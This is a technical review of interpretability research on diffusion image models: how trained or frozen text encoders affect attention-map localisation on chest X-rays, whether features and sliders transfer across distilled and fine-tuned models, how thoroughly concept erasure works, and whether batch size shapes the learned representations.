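| Pneumothorax (air outside the lung) | 245 | 81 | 74 | 0.97 | 0.68 |
| Average | 1,162 | 54 | 79 | 0.133 | 0.920 |

Before fine-tuning, the average AUC-ROC was 60.6 and the average contrast-to-noise ratio (CNR) was 0.321. Compared with these averages, fine-tuning with a trained encoder made localisation worse, while fine-tuning with a frozen encoder made it much better. The map's highest point was inside the box in 45% of cases with the frozen encoder and in 10% with the trained one. The original model's scores for single diseases are not usable, because two tables in the paper list them in different orders.

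The averages count every test case equally, so pneumothorax has a large effect on them. Without it, the trained encoder's CNR falls from 0.133 to about −0.09 and its AUC-ROC to about 47, slightly below chance. Its good result for pneumothorax also varied widely between training runs, with a standard deviation of 0.33 in CNR, and Dombrowski and colleagues suspect random artefacts.

The decision to keep the sign of the CNR strongly affected the results. In a single run, the trained encoder averaged 0.075 with the sign and 0.386 without it, while the frozen encoder scored about 0.94 either way.

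The unequal number of steps weakens the comparison. The study gives no localisation score for the trained encoder after 30,000 steps, so some of the damage could have come from the longer training. The study does show that the damage is hard to undo. When the researchers froze the encoder after 60,000 steps and trained the U-Net for another 10,000, the AUC-ROC was still only 52.

### How disease words lose their maps

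The trained model still had usable location information, but in its map for the end-of-text token. Dombrowski and colleagues scored the maps for the start-of-text and end-of-text tokens and for every word that occurred more than 25 times in the test phrases. On the atelectasis images, the trained model's map for "atelectasis" had a CNR of −0.23, while its map for the end-of-text token had 0.80. For edema, the scores were 0.13 and 0.90. Across all diseases, the end-of-text token reached 0.68 with the trained encoder, close to its 0.72 with the frozen one.

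This token can do so well because its vector includes information from the whole phrase before it. Dombrowski and colleagues think learning the text vectors and image generation together was too difficult, so the model never connected disease words to the right regions.

Another possible reason is that cross-attention ignores the order of the text vectors. Each image location receives the sum $\sum_i a_i v_i$, where the value $v_i$ and the score used to compute the weight $a_i$ both come from the text vector at position $i$. If the text encoder swapped the vectors for "edema" and the end-of-text token, the two tokens would swap attention maps, but the sum would have the same terms in a different order. The layer's output, the predicted noise and the training loss would therefore stay the same. Since the loss doesn't favour keeping the meaning of "edema" at the position of that word, a trained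 encoder can move it to another position, while a frozen encoder cannot.

This would explain why 10,000 further steps with the encoder frozen did not help, since the meaning had already moved by then. It also weakens the conclusion that the trained model has no semantic understanding of its prompts. If the disease can be located in the end-of-text token's map, the model has connected the text to the image, even if the disease word's own map does not show it. The maps are still less useful in practice, because a single token's map cannot show which part of a long report corresponds to which region.

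### The same comparison on everyday photographs

To test whether fine-tuning itself ruins the maps, Dombrowski and colleagues repeated the comparison on MS-COCO, a collection of captioned everyday photographs. They trained on 98,169 of them with one graphics card and a batch size of only 16. They tested on images whose captions named the object, which favours prominent objects.

| Text encoder | Steps | FID | AUC-ROC |
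|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0 | 26.1 | 91.8 |
| Trained | 10,000 | 29.5 | 79.0 |
| Trained | 150,000 | 25.0 | 90.1 |
| Frozen | 10,000 | 25.8 | 91.3 |
| Frozen | 150,000 | 19.4 | 91.5 |

Localisation barely changed with the frozen encoder, but fell by almost 13 points with the trained one before nearly recovering, so training the encoder does not always do permanent damage. The model with the frozen encoder also produced better images, so there was no trade-off between image quality and localisation on these photographs.

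The difference from the X-ray result is probably related to vocabulary. Before this fine-tuning, Stable Diffusion already had good maps for words such as "bird", but most disease names were unfamiliar. MS-COCO photographs may also have been in its original training data. More images alone would not explain the recovery, because the encoder was trained on 2.4 million photographs in this experiment and more than six times as many X-rays in the other. But it received more updates on the photographs, and nobody has reported results for 150,000 steps on X-rays.

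### Varied text or accurate text

Radiology reports are long and vary in wording, and Dombrowski and colleagues suspected that this variety made the trained encoder's task harder. So they trained models on three kinds of text: the original impressions, the disease name alone, and synthetic impressions from ChatGPT. For the synthetic text, they generated 100 impressions per disease and picked one at random for each image during training. They tested all the models on real phrases that named the disease.

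| Training text | Variety | CNR, trained encoder | CNR, frozen encoder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real impressions | high | 0.15 | 0.95 |
| ChatGPT impressions | medium | 0.22 | 0.42 |
| Disease names | low | 0.29 | 0.80 |

The table does not support their conclusion that maximising the variety of the prompts also maximises interpretability. With the frozen encoder, the least varied text scored almost twice as high as the text with medium variety. With the trained encoder, the scores rose as variety fell, although all three were poor.

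The accuracy of the training text fits the frozen encoder's scores better than its variety does. A real impression describes the image it belongs to, and a disease name is at least correct. A ChatGPT impression picked at random might mention the "left lower lobe" for an image in which the right lung is affected. The researchers' examples of the synthetic text include both left-sided and right-sided findings. A model trained this way learns to discount location words, and perhaps the words around them. Real impressions also had the advantage of being the most similar to the test phrases. An experiment on variety alone would need several correct wordings for each image.

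### The cost in image quality

The trained text encoder gave a better FID on X-rays than the frozen one, 61.9 compared with 75.5. The scores were 7.7 and 10.1 when FID was computed with features from DenseNet-121, a network trained on X-rays, instead of Inception.

These differences are weak evidence of whether the images show the right disease. Dombrowski and colleagues ran an existing disease classifier on the generated images, and it reached an average AUC-ROC of 77.3 on those from the trained encoder and 77.1 on those from the frozen one, compared with 84.6 on real X-rays. The frozen encoder was ahead for six of the eight diseases, though often by less than a point. The trained encoder was far ahead only for pneumothorax (79.6 to 70.1), also the only disease that its attention maps located better. The trained model could therefore draw most diseases about as well as the frozen one, even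 though its attention maps for their names were useless.

The number of training steps does not explain the whole FID gap. An earlier comparison in *RoentGen* trained Stable Diffusion 1.4 for 60,000 steps with each method, and the trained encoder was still ahead. But the advantage reversed in a later study, *Pixels Under Pressure* (TehraniNasab, Kumar and Arbel, 2025), which fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 1.5 on another collection, CheXpert, with prompts that all followed the template "Chest X-ray of a subject with" a disease.

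| Study | Prompts | X-ray FID, trained encoder | X-ray FID, frozen encoder |
|---|---|---|---|
| *RoentGen* | real impressions | 3.6 | 9.2 |
| Dombrowski and colleagues | real impressions | 7.7 | 10.1 |
| TehraniNasab and colleagues | template | 6.57 | 3.42 |

The scores are comparable only within a row, because the studies used different test images. The reversal may have occurred because a template with a handful of disease names leaves the text encoder little to learn and makes overfitting easier. In the template study, a classifier also recognised each of the five requested diseases more often in images generated with the frozen encoder. The results were less clear when TehraniNasab and colleagues trained new classifiers on the synthetic images alone and tested them on real ones. For cardiomegaly, images from the trained encoder gave an accuracy of 77.9%, compared with 37.4% for the frozen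 one.

Another run by Dombrowski and colleagues also suggests that the trade-off is avoidable. They trained a frozen-encoder model only on X-rays taken from back to front, the standard view, for 30,000 steps with a batch size of 128. Its FID was 48.0 and its X-ray FID 3.5, both better than the trained encoder's scores in the main experiment. Its localisation AUC-ROC was 76.9, only slightly worse than in the main frozen runs, even though the test set included views absent from its training data. Some of the gain in FID must come from the narrower task, but restricting the view evidently affected image quality more than freezing the encoder did.

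The measurement is also a problem. In *CheXGenBench*, Dutt, Sanchez and colleagues (2025) argue that neither Inception nor DenseNet-121 is adequate for judging X-rays, because Inception was trained on photographs and DenseNet-121 is outdated. They compared eleven image generators using a newer network trained on 838,000 X-rays. With this network, a fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 2 had an FID of 195, and Sana, a newer and smaller model, had 54. They also found that generators did best on the diseases most common in training, so a good overall FID can hide poor images of rare diseases.

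### A frozen encoder trained on X-ray reports

If a frozen encoder helps because its word vectors keep their meaning, an encoder already trained on medical vocabulary should help more. *Generate to Ground* (Nützel, Dombrowski and Kainz, 2025) tested this by fine-tuning Stable Diffusion 1.5 with either its own CLIP encoder or CXR-BERT, keeping the encoder frozen in both cases. CXR-BERT was trained on radiology reports and X-rays together. Part of its training matched individual words to image regions, so it had already learned something close to the task in the test.

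They compared the results with those of BioViL, which matches reports with X-rays and is the source of CXR-BERT, and with BioViL-L, an improved version.

| Method | Mean overlap (IoU) | CNR |
|---|---|---|
| BioViL | 0.266 | 1.03 |
| BioViL-L | 0.284 | 1.14 |
| Diffusion model, frozen CLIP | 0.409 | 0.72 |
| Diffusion model, frozen CXR-BERT | 0.54 | 1.21 |

CXR-BERT was clearly better than CLIP on both scores. Nützel and colleagues also emphasise that its overlap is about twice that of BioViL, but much of this difference comes from the scoring. They fitted a cut-off to each diffusion map, whereas the BioViL scores come from an earlier paper that averaged over five fixed cut-offs. In their supplementary tests, a diffusion model with another frozen encoder, OpenCLIP, had an AUC-ROC of only 57, but with fitted cut-offs its overlap was still 0.33, higher than BioViL-L's. CXR-BERT's CNR, which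 doesn't depend on a cut-off, was only about 6% higher than BioViL-L's.

A post-processing step raised the CNR slightly further, to 1.26. It combines the start token's map with maps from a separate run that starts from pure noise. For pneumothorax, it lowered the CNR from 0.45 to 0.28, because the maps it combines were already poor for that disease.

A frozen encoder does not guarantee good maps, even one trained on medical data. Nützel and colleagues tried six frozen encoders with the same procedure. CXR-BERT's maps had an AUC-ROC of 86.6, compared with 77.8 for RadBERT, which was trained on radiology text, and 74.1 for ordinary CLIP. Two other medical encoders, CXR-CLIP and Med-KEBERT, did worse than ordinary CLIP, at 69.8 and 68.9. The researchers attribute CXR-BERT's result to its word-to-region training, which is plausible, but the encoders differ in too many ways to be sure.

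Again, the better a model was at localisation, the worse its image quality. The X-ray FID was 18.0 with frozen CXR-BERT, 14.5 with frozen CLIP and 7.7 with trained CLIP. The trained CLIP figure comes from the earlier study, which used Stable Diffusion 2, and the other two models are new. Frozen CLIP scored 10.1 in that study, and the difference of 4.4 between its two results is larger than the difference of 3.5 between frozen CLIP and frozen CXR-BERT.

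*RoentGen* had found the opposite for frozen medical encoders. When the U-Net started from random weights, frozen CLIP gave an X-ray FID of 16.5, while RadBERT and SapBERT, another medical encoder, gave 6.7 and 6.0. The U-Net's starting weights may explain the disagreement. Nützel and colleagues began with a U-Net that had already learned to use CLIP's vectors, so switching to CXR-BERT discarded some of that training, whereas a U-Net with random weights had none to lose. It's therefore unclear whether good localisation itself reduces image quality.

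### How much the prompt gives away

Radiologists often write where a disease is, so a model given a phrase such as "right basilar consolidation" could highlight the base of the right lung without recognising consolidation. Using only the map for "consolidation" does not solve this, because the encoder has mixed "right basilar" into that word's vector.

Another test by Nützel and colleagues shows how large this effect can be. In one version, the model generated a new image from the phrase without receiving the real X-ray, and its maps still matched the boxes on the real X-ray with an AUC-ROC of 75.3. When the model received the real X-ray, with fresh noise at every step, the score rose to 86.6. Chance is 50, so roughly two-thirds of the score above chance was available from the phrase and from where each disease usually occurs. For frozen CLIP, the scores were 66.1 and 74.1, which gives the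 same proportion.

In *Zero-Shot Medical Phrase Grounding with Off-the-shelf Diffusion Models*, Vilouras, Sanchez and colleagues (2024) found further signs of this in a public model, which they used without fine-tuning. Another group had trained the model on 368,960 X-rays with a frozen CLIP encoder. Vilouras and colleagues ran the sampler backwards, from the clean X-ray towards noise, with an empty prompt. At each step they also ran the network with the real phrase, but only to record its attention maps. They averaged these maps over four middle layers and the middle noise levels.

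The average AUC-ROC was 73.9, about the same as the 73.7 of BioViL-T, a later version of BioViL. This supports the finding that diffusion models with frozen encoders can locate diseases, though the study had no trained encoder for comparison. The CNR was 0.84, compared with 1.33 for BioViL-T. For pneumothorax, the AUC-ROC was 49.5, about chance level. In a separate test on phrases that named the disease, the maps for all words together had a CNR of 0.76, compared with 0.31 for the disease name alone. Vilouras and colleagues attribute the difference to words for location and severity.

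In a follow-up, *Anatomy-Grounded Weakly Supervised Prompt Tuning for Chest X-ray Latent Diffusion Models*, Vilouras, Stogiannidis and colleagues (2025) view the same kind of model much less favourably and write that it has not learned to match clinical text to the right areas. Its average CNR was 0.93, almost the same as the 0.920 that Dombrowski and colleagues described as excellent localisation. A smooth blob centred on the radiologist's box scores 2.11, so both models score less than half as high as a very good map.

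The follow-up improved the maps by training only the input vectors for location words, such as "left" and "apical", while the text encoder and the U-Net stayed frozen. The training objective rewarded maps that covered the usual position of the named region, which the researchers calculated from 1,000 annotated X-rays. Training used 6,480 images and a batch size of one, and took about three hours on a single graphics card. The average CNR rose from 0.93 to 1.37, and the CNR for pneumothorax rose from −0.07 to 1.38.

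Training part of the text side can therefore improve localisation when the objective rewards it, although the exchange of vectors showed that noise prediction does not. This method teaches the model where "left apical" is, but probably nothing new about what a pneumothorax looks like.

Two radiologists rated 400 of the improved maps from 1 to 5 and gave average scores of 3.27 and 3.22. Their ratings correlated with CNR at 0.60 and 0.54. CNR therefore partly reflects how experts judge map quality, including when a map is good because the phrase indicated the location.

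Dombrowski and colleagues fine-tuned some models only on disease names, and the results are some evidence that location words do not explain everything. The model with the frozen text encoder reached a CNR of 0.80, although its fine-tuning text never mentioned a location. It could still have learned a typical position for each disease, since an enlarged heart, for example, is always in roughly the same place. They did not compare their models with a fixed map for each disease, which would have tested this.

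### What localisation leaves untested

Every X-ray in the localisation test shows the disease named in the prompt, so the test doesn't measure whether a model can detect the disease. Vilouras and colleagues also tested detection, a harder task, in their follow-up, using the frozen model before any tuning. They compared how well it predicted the noise under the prompt "pneumothorax" and under a prompt for a healthy chest. The difference separated X-rays with pneumothorax from healthy ones with an AUC-ROC of only 0.52.

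Localisation is also a poor guide to the text embedding space. *RoentGen* reports that training the text encoder alongside the U-Net improved the encoder's representation of pneumothorax by 25%. By that measure, training made the text vectors more informative about a disease, but in the later study the same method produced worse maps for most disease words.

The layer activations are even harder to judge from word maps. Swapping the vectors for "edema" and the end-of-text token doesn't change the output of any cross-attention layer, so every later activation in the U-Net also stays the same. The model would have the same h-space directions, sparse autoencoder features and probe accuracy before and after the swap, but it could pass the localisation test for "edema" before and fail it after. A model can therefore produce a bad map for a disease word and still have an orderly h-space.

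The two X-ray models differ by more than such an exchange, so their activations may well differ in quality. Dombrowski and colleagues did not test this with probes, directions or sparse autoencoders. A simple first experiment would be to fit the same kind of linear probe for each disease to both U-Nets, searching all layers and noise levels, with a prompt that names no disease.

Another useful experiment would be to replace one text vector at a time in the trained model. Starting from a prompt for edema, a researcher could replace only the end-of-text vector with the one from a healthy prompt and check whether the edema disappears from the generated image. Schaerf found that this token had no relevance to the final image in general-purpose diffusion models, so its good map on X-rays does not prove that it controls what the model draws. If the edema remained, the researcher could then replace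 the vectors for the disease word and the padding tokens in the same way.

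## Whether features survive distillation and other fine-tuning

Few people use a text-to-image model straight from its first training run. SDXL Turbo, for example, is a faster model derived from Stable Diffusion XL (SDXL), and users add their own styles and subjects to both. If each round of later training rearranged the activations, researchers would have to search for directions and features again in every new version.

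### What later training changes

| Kind of training | What the model learns from | Intended result |
|---|---|---|
| Personalisation | a few pictures of one subject or style | the model can draw it on request |
| Distillation | a slower model's predictions, sometimes with a second network that judges realism | similar pictures in one to eight steps |
| Preference tuning | ratings from people or from a scoring model | pictures that people like better |
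| Concept erasure | the name of an unwanted concept, or pictures of it | the model stops drawing it |

Each kind can update all the weights or only some of them. Several erasure methods, for instance, edit only the cross-attention layers. A cheaper option is low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes a weight matrix $W$ and trains two thin matrices whose product is added to it:

$$W'=W+BA$$

If $W$ is 1,280 × 1,280, it contains 1,638,400 numbers. With a rank of 32, $B$ is 1,280 × 32 and $A$ is 32 × 1,280, so the adapter has 81,920 numbers, 5% as many. *APT* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2025), a study of personalisation, uses this rank.

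The adapter changes a layer's output for an activation $h$ from $Wh$ to $Wh+B(Ah)$. $A$ maps the activation to 32 numbers, which $B$ uses as weights in a sum of 32 directions. With a rank of one, the extra term is $(a\cdot h)\,b$, a fixed direction $b$ with a strength that depends on the activation. An adapter is therefore closely related to the edit $h+\lambda d$. *Concept Sliders* (2023) uses adapters to control one attribute at a time, such as age. The user multiplies $BA$ by a number to set the strength, and can combine many sliders.

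### Moving directions and dictionaries between related models

A direction found in one network normally has no meaning in another, because nothing makes networks trained from different random weights arrange their hidden units in the same order. Swapping two units in a layer, along with all their incoming and outgoing weights, leaves every generated image unchanged, but a direction that used the first unit now acts on the second. A fine-tuned model starts with the original model's ordering, so a direction can keep working unless training rearranges the activations it relies on. Successful transfer is good evidence that this has not happened. A failed transfer is harder to interpret, because the concept may have disappeared or merely moved.

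Gandikota and Bau (2025) ran the broadest test in *Distilling Diversity and Control in Diffusion Models*. They trained sliders and style adapters on SDXL, then added them without further training to four versions of SDXL, each distilled with a different method. The next table shows the percentage change in CLIP score relative to the unedited image.

| Model using the adapter | Age | Smile | Muscular | Lego | Watercolour style | Crayon style | Average |
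|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SDXL itself | 20.4 | 19.7 | 34.6 | 32.2 | 34.3 | 32.7 | 29.0 |
| DMD2 | 17.8 | 21.4 | 26.7 | 26.8 | 31.4 | 27.8 | 25.3 |
| LCM | 27.1 | 19.5 | 33.8 | 26.0 | 29.6 | 24.7 | 26.8 |
| Turbo | 19.0 | 33.5 | 39.0 | 30.3 | 27.5 | 29.5 | 29.8 |
| Lightning | 24.8 | 14.0 | 33.2 | 29.7 | 39.2 | 32.5 | 28.9 |

On average, the adapters kept between 87% and 103% of their effect, but individual adapters varied more. The smile slider, for example, was much stronger in Turbo than in SDXL and weaker in Lightning, so a user would have to adjust its strength for each model. The scores don't measure whether the rest of the picture stayed the same, and Gandikota and Bau don't compare these adapters with ones trained on the distilled models themselves. For transfer from distilled models to SDXL, they show only example pictures, and they left out LCM because they had trouble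 training adapters on it.

Zeng and colleagues did a smaller test of this kind for *SCALEX*, which finds its h-space directions with a distillation adapter switched on. When they removed the adapter and added the "male to female" direction to ordinary Stable Diffusion 1.5, it still changed the people in their example pictures. They argue that the two h-spaces match because distillation trains the fast model to reproduce the slow one's pictures. But models can produce the same pictures with different h-spaces, as the swapped units show, so the shared starting weights are probably the more important reason.

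Dictionaries can also transfer from a distilled model back to its teacher. Xu and colleagues reused the *D-Scope* sparse autoencoders (SAEs) from SANA-Sprint in its slower teacher, SANA. The scores below are for SANA and, as before, are multiplied by 1,000.

| Edit to the SANA teacher | Gain towards the target | Change outside the region |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 |
| New prompt, same noise | 39.3 | 421 |
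| Direction from the teacher's own paired activations | 34.8 | 219 |
| One SAE feature, best dictionary | 30.0 | 242 |
| One SAE feature, average of 15 dictionaries | 28.4 | 239 |

The SAE features' average gain was only 7% smaller on the teacher than on SANA-Sprint, where it was 30.6. That was 82% of the paired direction's gain on the teacher and 79% on SANA-Sprint, though the paired direction was weaker on the teacher. The features also changed more outside the region on the teacher than on SANA-Sprint, where the change was 160, but so did every other kind of edit. In both models, the SAE features changed the surroundings about 9% more than the paired direction did. The same dictionary worked best on both models, and the same two were weakest.

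Xu and colleagues did not train an SAE on the teacher, so nobody knows how much better one would do. Picking the best strength for each case also inflates the gains, as it does in their main experiment.

Surkov and colleagues found that their SAEs for one-step SDXL Turbo also reconstruct the activations of the original SDXL well throughout a 20-step generation. Their successful edits to SDXL with individual features are stronger evidence that the features are shared, because their best SAEs use 160 features at a time and a different mixture of them could produce good reconstruction.

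### What distillation does change

Distilled models produce less varied pictures. Gandikota and Bau generated 100 pictures for each of five prompts and measured how different they looked from one another. The average distance was 0.337 for SDXL and 0.264 for a distilled version. If distillation leaves the concept directions in place, something else must reduce the variety.

They looked for the cause by computing, at each step, the final image implied by the current noise prediction. In the distilled models, the main structure appeared after the first step, whereas SDXL needed about 30% of its steps. They then ran the first of four steps with SDXL and the other three with the distilled model. This raised the average distance to 0.350, slightly above SDXL's. FID, measured on ordinary captions, was 12.7 for SDXL, 15.5 for the distilled model and 10.8 for the combination.

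This handover passes on only the partly denoised grid, so it does not test whether the layer activations match. But it suggests that much of the variety disappears in the first step and that the later steps can still handle varied layouts. *SliderSpace* (2025) gives further evidence that a distilled model can still produce the missing variety. It found 64 general-purpose sliders in a distilled SDXL, and applying random combinations of them brought the FID almost back to the undistilled model's.

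Timing may matter more than variety for interpretability. In Stable Diffusion 1.4, layout edits worked early in generation, and style edits worked best in the middle. A one-step model has no separate stages, so a direction can transfer to it but can no longer be applied at a particular stage.

### Personalisation and an attempt to reorganise a model

Personalisation trains on so few pictures that the model can easily memorise them. Chae and colleagues found that DreamBooth, a common method that ties a subject to a rare word, changed the attention maps for the whole prompt, not only for the word naming the subject. The generated pictures changed similarly. When asked for a backpack, ordinary SDXL sometimes draws a person wearing it, but the personalised model tended to draw the backpack alone.

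Their remedy, APT, runs the original and the personalised model side by side and penalises differences between them. One penalty compares the attention maps for all words. Two more compare the mean and the standard deviation of the activations at each layer:

$$L_\mu=\sum_l\left\lVert\mu(h_\theta^{(l)})-\mu(h_\phi^{(l)})\right\rVert^2,\qquad L_\sigma=\sum_l\left\lVert\sigma(h_\theta^{(l)})-\sigma(h_\phi^{(l)})\right\rVert^2$$

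Here $h_\theta^{(l)}$ is the personalised model's activation at layer $l$ and $h_\phi^{(l)}$ is the original's. Chae and colleagues report that their full method preserves more of what the original model tends to generate, including the person with the backpack.

The mean and standard deviation constrain activations only loosely. Swapping two values, such as 1 and 3, changes neither statistic, so activations could trade places without penalty. The evidence of drift is also limited, because the attention maps are only examples and Chae and colleagues did not test whether old directions still worked. Gandikota and Bau's style adapters, also a kind of personalisation, worked in models with different weights. This shows that the new style relied on activations the models share, but not that the older concepts were left undisturbed.

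While personalisation can disturb a model by accident, reorganising one on purpose seems to be difficult. Meng and colleagues, whose transformers learned better representations when trained from scratch with long skip connections, also tried adding such connections to a finished model, PixArt-Sigma. Their first method trained the new connections alone and then the whole network, but the pictures did not recover as they had hoped. The second started with connections that had no effect:

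$$x\leftarrow x+\text{Linear}(\text{Norm}(\text{skip}))$$

The linear layer's weights all began at zero, so the model initially behaved as before. An extra loss term then penalized noise in the middle layers and rewarded it in the early layers. It measured noise by comparing the activations with a blurred copy.

The activations became only slightly more useful for finding matching points in two photographs. The best and worst layers stayed roughly where they were, and the second peak in quality that is typical of models with skip connections did not appear. The middle layers became less noisy but stayed noisier than those of HunyuanDiT, a transformer that had skip connections from the start. Meng and colleagues think that a network that has learned to carry noise and image information together cannot easily learn to separate them, and that learning to do so might take as much training as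 training from scratch.

That is plausible, but their training pictures came from PixArt-Sigma itself, so the original weights already suited them well and needed little change. New data or a stronger extra loss might have had a larger effect.

There seems to be no comparable evidence for preference tuning. An easy first test would be to add the SDXL sliders to a preference-tuned SDXL in the same way as to the distilled versions.

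### Concepts that are erased or only disconnected

Concept erasure is the hardest case for the idea that features survive fine-tuning, because its purpose is to remove one. *When Are Concepts Erased From Diffusion Models?* (Lu, Kriplani and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes two ways erasure could work. The prompt might no longer lead to the concept, although the rest of the network could still generate it, or the model might lose the ability to generate it. Prompting with the concept's name can't distinguish the two, because the model generates something else in both cases.

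They tested seven erasure methods on Stable Diffusion 1.4. Methods that mainly change how the prompt steers generation often left the concept recoverable. Methods that make the concept less likely removed it more thoroughly but did more damage to other concepts. After three of these more thorough methods, a classifier recognised unrelated concepts in 52% to 60% of pictures, compared with 70% to 75% after the other four methods tested. Some of the tests give the model part of a picture that already shows the concept, so the model can pass them without much remaining knowledge of it. *Erased or Dormant?* (Liu and Zhang, 2025) studied whether erasure by two of the same methods can be reversed and also found serious limitations.

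The most direct comparison of features before and after erasure is by Shi, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *What Remains After Concept Erasure?*. They trained SAEs on the original model only, froze them, and used them to read the activations of both models. For each feature, they measured how much its average coefficient differs between two prompts that are identical except for the concept, such as "cat" and "dog". If this difference is $c_{orig}$ in the original model and $c_{edit}$ in the edited one, the share that persists is

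$$R=\frac{c_{edit}}{c_{orig}}$$

with values below 0 set to 0 and values above 1 set to 1. A feature whose difference falls from 2.0 to 0.5 has $R=0.25$.

A low $R$ may mean either that the later layers can no longer use the feature or that the edited cross-attention layers have stopped activating it. To distinguish these cases, Shi and colleagues added the weakened features to the edited model's activations, each in proportion to its $c_{orig}$. They chose the overall strength on one set of scenes and checked on other scenes whether the concept returned. Across six erasure methods and 13 concepts, everyday objects and nudity often returned, but most artistic styles and copyrighted characters did not. Adding random features at the same strengths had much less effect.

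For objects, this suggests that erasure often disconnects the prompt from layers that can still draw the concept. It is not proof, because the added features come from the original model and might supply what the edited model has lost. Some apparent recoveries also produced only a texture or a body part.

It is also ambiguous when an edit fails to bring back a style, because the style may have been erased or the edit may have been too crude to restore it. In *Look But Don't Touch with Sparse Autoencoders for Unlearning in Diffusion Models*, Cassano, Renzulli and colleagues (2026) found that SAE features detect objects reliably, but that editing with them often pushes the activations outside their normal range and spoils the picture.

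In *Concept Acupuncturist*, Xiahou, Qin and colleagues (2026) use SAEs to erase a concept. They turn down the concept's features, then train a single block of SDXL Turbo to produce the corrected activations without the SAE. Comparing features before and after training, they report that the concept's features changed as intended and that others were preserved. The change is partly built in, because the block was trained to match activations in which those features had been turned down, so the preservation of other features is the more informative finding.

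An SAE trained only on the original model also has no entry for a feature that first appears during fine-tuning. Researchers who study language models address this with crosscoders, which learn one dictionary for two models and give each feature a separate direction in each model. A feature is new if its direction in the original model is close to zero. *Delta-Crosscoder* (2026), which develops the method for small fine-tuning changes, cites a growing body of work in which fine-tuning mostly adjusts what a language model already does and adds little new. The slider and dictionary transfers suggest that the same may be true of image models, but those experiments covered only features that existed before fine-tuning.

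## Batch size and length of training

Most fine-tuned and distilled models start from the weights of a public model, so they inherit whatever structure its original training produced. According to Dombrowski and colleagues, the batch size of 2,048 used in Stable Diffusion's original training gave the model a joint representation of text and images, which made its latent space interpretable.

They make these claims in passing, while introducing their fine-tuning experiment on a single graphics card. They support the claims by citing their own paper from the year before, and never train two models that differ only in batch size.

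### The paper behind the claim

That earlier paper, in which Dombrowski and colleagues outlined birds without labels, does not test batch size either, and the number 2,048 does not appear in it. It only reports the batch sizes used, which were 32 for the separate segmentation network and 256 for fine-tuning on X-rays.

The paper shows that a pretrained model's attention maps can locate birds, dogs, cars and people. But it attributes this to the attention layers, which compute a weight for each word at each image location, and not to batch size. Every model with cross-attention produces such weights, whatever its batch size. The claim about 2,048 is therefore a hypothesis that theory or other experiments would have to support.

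### What a larger batch changes

The diffusion loss scores each training image separately. If $\ell_i$ is the loss on image $i$, with its own noise and noise level, an update follows the average gradient

$$g_B=\frac1B\sum_{i=1}^{B}\nabla\ell_i,\qquad \mathbb{E}[g_B]=\nabla L$$

The second equation holds for every batch size $B$. Batches of 16 and 2,048 move the weights in the same direction on average, but the larger batch has less random error. The loss does not reward the network for telling the images in a batch apart.

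Contrastive training, which produced CLIP, works differently. The network receives $B$ images with their captions and has to pick the right caption for each image out of all $B$. With $s_{ij}$ as the matching score between image $i$ and caption $j$, the loss in this direction is

$$L=-\frac1B\sum_{i=1}^{B}\log\frac{e^{s_{ii}}}{\sum_{j=1}^{B}e^{s_{ij}}}$$

and CLIP averages it with the same loss for picking the image that fits a caption. Here the batch size is part of the task, because the other captions are the wrong answers. Suppose the right caption always scores 5 points above every wrong one.

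| Batch size | Wrong captions | Loss when guessing | Probability given to the right caption |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 15 | 2.8 | 91% |
| 2,048 | 2,047 | 7.6 | 7% |
| 79,000 | 78,999 | 11.3 | 0.2% |

The same network looks almost fully trained in the first row and poor in the last. Recognising a dog is enough to find the right caption in a batch of 16, which may contain only one dog, but a batch of 79,000 contains many, so the network has to use the breed, pose or background. A large batch therefore quite plausibly improves a joint representation of text and images under this loss, but this argument does not apply to the diffusion loss.

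In some training methods, the examples in a batch do interact. Ordinary diffusion training draws the noise for each image independently, but *Immiscible Diffusion* (2024) presents a method that matches noise samples to images across the whole batch. A larger batch therefore offers more possible pairings.

Batch size can still affect an ordinary diffusion model through the random error in its updates. Two runs with the same average gradient can end at different weights if one of them is noisier. A common approximation for the number of steps $S$ needed to reach a given loss is

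$$S=S_{min}\left(1+\frac{B_{crit}}{B}\right)$$

where $B_{crit}$ is the critical batch size. Well below it, doubling the batch nearly halves the number of steps. Well above it, the gradient is already accurate and a larger batch saves little. With $S_{min}=100{,}000$ and $B_{crit}=2{,}000$, a batch of 500 needs 500,000 steps and 250 million images, while a batch of 8,000 needs 125,000 steps and a billion images.

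The critical batch size depends on the training run and isn't a threshold at which training starts to work. *How to Allocate Your Tokens?* (2026) reports that in language models it grows with compute, mostly because longer runs use more data. *Scaling Behavior of Discrete Diffusion Language Models* (2025) reports that the best batch size for models that generate text by diffusion rises almost in proportion to the number of training tokens. *The Design Space of Tri-Modal Masked Diffusion Models* (2026) reports that any batch below the critical size gives the same final loss, provided that the other optimiser settings follow a suitable scaling rule. These models work with discrete tokens rather than noisy images, so their numbers may not apply to Stable Diffusion, but none of the three papers gives a reason to expect a special effect at a batch size of 2,048.

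### Whether the text encoder supplies the joint representation

Batch size was part of the training task for one network in Stable Diffusion, its text encoder. Version 2 uses the text encoder of a ViT-H-14 CLIP model from the open-source OpenCLIP project. The model's release name ends in "s32B-b79K", which stands for 32 billion training samples and a batch size of about 79,000, nearly 40 times that of the diffusion training. Version 1 uses the text encoder of an OpenAI CLIP model, which OpenAI trained with a batch size of 32,768.

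The joint representation could therefore have existed before diffusion training began, and the denoiser only learned to use it. This would fit the X-ray results, in which freezing the text encoder preserved the attention maps. If so, Dombrowski and colleagues would be right that a large batch mattered, but it would be the batch used to pretrain the text encoder, not the one used to train the diffusion model.

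This explanation is incomplete, however, because CLIP's loss compares one vector for the whole caption with one vector for the whole image. It does not require the vector at the position of "dog" to match the part of the image that contains the dog. Cross-attention has its own query and key weights, which are learned during diffusion training. CLIP may make the words easier to tell apart visually, but the denoiser still has to learn where in the image each one belongs.

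Other models show that a contrastive text encoder isn't necessary for linking words to image regions. Google's Imagen takes its word vectors from T5, a language model trained on text alone, yet Hertz and colleagues could control the layout of its pictures through the attention maps. FLUX.1 also uses T5, and ConceptAttention located objects in it better than the older method did in Stable Diffusion. On X-rays, the frozen encoder RadBERT, trained on radiology text, gave slightly better maps than frozen CLIP. In these models, the link between words and image regions must have come largely from training the denoiser.

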